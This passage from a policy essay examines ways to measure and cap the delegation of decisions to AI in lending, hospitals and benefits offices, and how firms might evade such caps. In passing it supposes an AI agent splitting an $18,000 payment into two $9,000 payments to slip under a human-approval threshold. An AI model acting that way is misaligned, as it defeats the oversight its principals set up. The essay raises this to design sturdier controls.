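A minimum human role can be set without calculating a total. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a decision by agreeing. The requirement would apply in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The minimum would vary with how much each area depends on legitimacy and on being able to reverse its decisions. They suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of coalitions as a measurable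 AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

A rule that requires human presence can still leave the software with a veto. Suppose the lender's largest loans need approval from both its software and a manager. Every coalition that can approve one of these loans then includes a person, so the lender meets the requirement. But the manager cannot approve a loan that the software has refused. A stricter rule would require that people be able to approve the loan without the software's agreement.

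The regulator would also need evidence that the people pay attention, such as the share of planted errors they catch. In its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, while people remain accountable. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale shaped the Board's advice on oversight. The Board also suggests that firms investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them.

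According to the consultation report, a firm could require human approval for any transaction above a certain value, keep agents from operating payment systems directly, and decide in advance what would trigger a change in the form of oversight. A value threshold is easy to apply because each transaction already has a monetary value, but an agent could avoid it by splitting a payment. With a threshold of $10,000, an agent could make a payment of $18,000 as two payments of $9,000 unless the firm also limited the daily total.

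DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Board published the final version in October, with more on agents, documentation and outside suppliers. Its 12 practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

Disclosure is the least demanding use of the measure. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest labels stating when and how a financial product uses AI, for example on an investment fund whose strategy AI determines. Organisations have less reason to distort a figure that triggers no penalty. But a label that merely mentions AI is nearly useless as a measure of delegation, because the lender, the hospital and the benefits office would all carry one.

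### Trained staff as a reserve

A cap on delegated hours does not reflect how well an organisation could cope with a failure. A ratio for delegation could reflect this only if the organisation held something against its exposure, as a bank holds capital.

Trained staff time is a natural candidate, because it uses the same unit as human-equivalent hours. An organisation's spare capacity is the number of hours a year that qualified people could spend on the delegated work without abandoning other necessary work. The spare capacity figures below are invented.

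| Organisation | Spare trained hours | Delegated hours | Staff-capacity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 3,000 | 150,000 | 2% |
| Hospital | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Benefits office | 10,000 | 50,000 | 20% |

The ratio's meaning is plain and does not depend on the rules. If their AI systems failed, the lender's staff could decide one in 50 applications, while the hospital's staff could read half the scans.

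A regulator cannot add up reserves of staff hours as it would bank capital. A bank can use the same capital to absorb a loss on a mortgage or a company loan, but a nurse cannot fill in for a loan officer. The three organisations have 23,000 spare hours between them, equal to 15% of the lender's delegated work, but 20,000 of those hours belong to people who have never assessed a loan. If the lender's AI failed, only the other 3,000 hours would be useful.

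The same problem arises inside one organisation. If 6,000 of the hospital's spare hours belonged to nurses and 4,000 to radiologists, the hospital could cover only 20% of the scans, not 50%. A regulator would therefore have to calculate a separate ratio for each skill.

Staff time also cannot be saved up the way a bank's capital can. Hours that staff did not need in March are no help in an outage in April. The lender's 3,000 hours a year amount to about 58 hours a week, enough for about 350 applications, while its AI decides more than 17,000 a week. Staff who take over can prevent further mistakes, but unlike capital, their time cannot compensate people for the mistakes AI has already made.

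The hospital has the best staff-capacity ratio but ranks worst on how soon people could take over completely, because it could read half the scans immediately but would need 180 days to recruit for the rest. The benefits office has little time to spare in normal conditions, but it could take all its former assessors off their current jobs within four days. A regulator that used only one of these measures could worry about the wrong organisation.

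A minimum ratio would at least give organisations a reason to keep people who know the work. If the minimum were 10%, the lender would need 12,000 more spare hours, or about seven more people. It could keep them in practice by having them recheck up to 72,000 of the AI's decisions a year, a task they could drop in an emergency. The lender could also use the rechecks to estimate how often the AI was wrong.

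Without such a rule, the reserve is likely to shrink. Danielsson warns that automation can hollow out junior risk and operations jobs, leaving firms less able to oversee their systems over time. A ratio based on staff hours, with no test of skill, may not show this decline. If the lender's staff fell out of practice and took 15 minutes per application instead of 10, their 3,000 hours would cover 12,000 applications, not 18,000. The reported ratio would stay at 2% while the actual cover fell to 1.3%.

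### Using bank capital for AI risks

Bank regulators could require more capital and liquid assets instead of adopting a new unit for exposure to AI delegation. Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that existing financial tools are probably sufficient to keep the system resilient if regulators adjust them. Capital rules for operational risk could reflect more frequent and sophisticated cyberattacks. Liquidity rules, which require banks to hold assets they can sell quickly, could assume faster withdrawals of deposits. A supervisor could also raise the capital requirement for a bank that used AI imprudently or oversaw it badly.

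The invented bank with 12 in capital and 135 in risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 8.9%. If its supervisor raised its total capital requirement from 8% to 9% because nobody was checking its loan software, the bank would need 12.15 in capital and fall just short. It would have a financial reason to improve its checks, and the supervisor would not have to calculate how much the bank had delegated.

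This approach depends on the supervisor's judgement of each bank, so it would not show whether delegation across all banks had grown too large. It also covers only institutions that hold regulatory capital, so it leaves out the hospital and the benefits office. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that capital rules may not address the dangers of relying on a few AI providers or on similar models, and that these dangers might require fundamental changes. They based their overall conclusion on developments up to autumn 2025 and say that later advances could require an entirely new approach.

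Cecchetti and colleagues also consider requiring AI providers to have "skin in the game", meaning that providers would lose money if their systems caused harm. Hedge fund investors already expect something similar when they want managers to put most of their own wealth into the fund. Cecchetti and colleagues note that courts would first need clear rules on who is responsible for what an AI system does.

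### One number, separate units or outright bans

People who want to limit delegation could choose one economy-wide number, a different unit for each sector, or no number at all.

An economy-wide number could show growth in total exposure that isn't visible in separate assessments, and a common limit would let organisations delegate less to AI without putting themselves at a disadvantage to less cautious rivals. Voters could also follow a single figure more easily than a hundred separate ones.

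A total can stay the same while more serious work moves to AI. Suppose a regulator capped the three organisations at their current 220,000 hours. The hospital could double the scans that AI reads alone, from 40,000 to 80,000, if the lender returned 120,000 small loan applications to its clerks. Each change involves 20,000 hours, so the total would not change. The regulator could give scans more weight, but would then have to defend the weights. The total would do less harm as a trigger for investigation than as a cap, because investigators could look at which work had been delegated.

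Using a separate unit for each sector avoids the dispute over weights. A health regulator could count scans and a financial regulator could count loans. Outsiders can confirm that a scan or loan took place, and each regulator would know which cases in its own sector were serious. Insurers already work this way, and Moon and Boudreaux would also set their minimum human roles area by area.

This arrangement is weakest when a failure crosses sectors. The lender, the hospital and the benefits office could each be within its own limit while all depending on the same AI model. The Financial Stability Board cites UK survey results in which the three most-used providers of AI models accounted for 44% of the providers that financial firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. A failure in another sector could also spread to finance. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs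 an energy grid or telecoms network and paralyses digital payments when it fails. A count of loans would not reveal that risk. The regulators would need a shared register of which organisations depend on which models, as well as their separate limits.

Bans on delegating particular decisions require the least measurement. A legislature could decide that software may never refuse a disability benefit or send someone to prison, and an inspector would only have to establish whether software had done so, without comparing a prison sentence with a loan. Bans also suit irreversible decisions, which are the hardest to weight. Cecchetti and colleagues add that keeping AI out of some financial activities could reduce links between firms and curb excessive trust in the technology.

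Danielsson doubts promises such as "We would never use AI for X" or "We will always have a human in the loop", which he sees as usually not credible as long as AI delivers significant savings. Danielsson and Uthemann explain that a firm begins by giving AI simple tasks and trusts it with harder ones as it does those well. In a competitive market, they add, firms that remove people gain an advantage over those that don't.

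The invented lender shows how strong the pressure can be. If loan staff cost $40 an hour, having them do the work that AI does alone would cost $6 million a year. The AI provider charges $3,600 for it, at $2 per million tokens. A manager who had promised to keep people in charge would have to justify the extra cost every year.

This is a stronger argument against voluntary promises than against laws. A law that bound every lender would remove the advantage of breaking the promise first, if it were enforced effectively. The saving would still tempt lenders to comply only on paper. A clerk who spends ten seconds approving each decision costs the lender $100,000 a year, far less than the $6 million for real assessments. The law would therefore need the same tests for attentive review that a minimum human role would need.

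Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that human involvement can be harmful in a fast crisis. If AI systems start selling assets within minutes, a central bank that waits for a committee to decide may act too late. They recommend emergency lending that starts automatically when markets cross a set threshold. A general ban on delegating important financial decisions could prohibit such automatic lending.

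Bans also miss any decision that nobody thought to name. A ban on automated benefit refusals would not stop AI from choosing which claims to investigate, which evidence to show the official and which answer to recommend. If people gradually lose influence through many such steps, each one may look too minor to ban.

### Relabelling, outsourcing and moving abroad

Some organisations will look for ways around any limit that costs them money. Besides padding its count of human decisions, the lender could relabel its AI as a scoring tool that only assists staff, or as ordinary software outside the legal definition of AI.

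Firms already label AI models inconsistently, even when they aren't trying to cheat. The Financial Stability Board found that when firms modify a model from an outside supplier, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. A limit on third-party AI would apply to some of these firms but not to others that had done the same thing.

Danielsson and Uthemann warn that a bank could use AI to find forms of borrowing that are economically equivalent but that the leverage ratio treats differently, perhaps through derivatives. A bank could also use AI to look for ways to arrange a loan process so that it narrowly avoids counting as delegated.

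A regulator could count every decision that no person examined, whatever technology produced it. The lender would then gain nothing by calling its AI a scoring tool, but the limit would cover all automation, not just AI.

Some delegation goes unreported because managers do not know about it. Employees use chatbots without permission, which Danielsson considers impossible to prevent entirely. If the hospital's doctors privately asked a chatbot for diagnoses and copied the answers into patients' records, those decisions would appear in the hospital's logs as the doctors' own.

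Outsourcing can lower an organisation's measured delegation without reducing the work done by AI. If the limit covered only a firm's own AI systems and the lender paid a credit agency to assess all its applications, the lender's delegated hours would fall from 150,000 to zero, even though the same software might still be deciding the same loans. The regulator could count the agency's work as the lender's, but if the agency also reported it, the 150,000 hours would be counted twice. One of the two therefore has to be responsible for reporting. The lender is the better choice if its regulator has no authority over the agency, and the lender could require the agency by contract to supply records.

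Longer supply chains are harder to follow. The lender's supplier may use another company's model, which may run in a third company's data centre. The Financial Stability Board suggests tracking how many of the ordinary business applications bought from outside suppliers rely on AI, since a firm may not realise that it depends on AI.

When a firm moves operations abroad, regulators have to decide which country's limit applies. Cecchetti and colleagues note that most AI providers are based outside the EU, which makes it possible to exploit differences between national rules, as happened earlier with online gambling. For many services, a regulator can avoid this problem by applying the limit where the customer lives. A lender with French borrowers would then count their loans toward the French limit, even if its AI ran in Singapore. The French regulator would still need access to records in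 Singapore to check the count.

This works less well for financial trading, where a firm can move the whole activity abroad and may have no local customers. Cecchetti and colleagues advise authorities to design circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far, so that trading does not shift to other countries. A limit on delegated trading would face the same risk unless the countries with large markets adopted it together. Cecchetti and colleagues support global coordination on AI policy but consider it particularly difficult in the current geopolitical climate.
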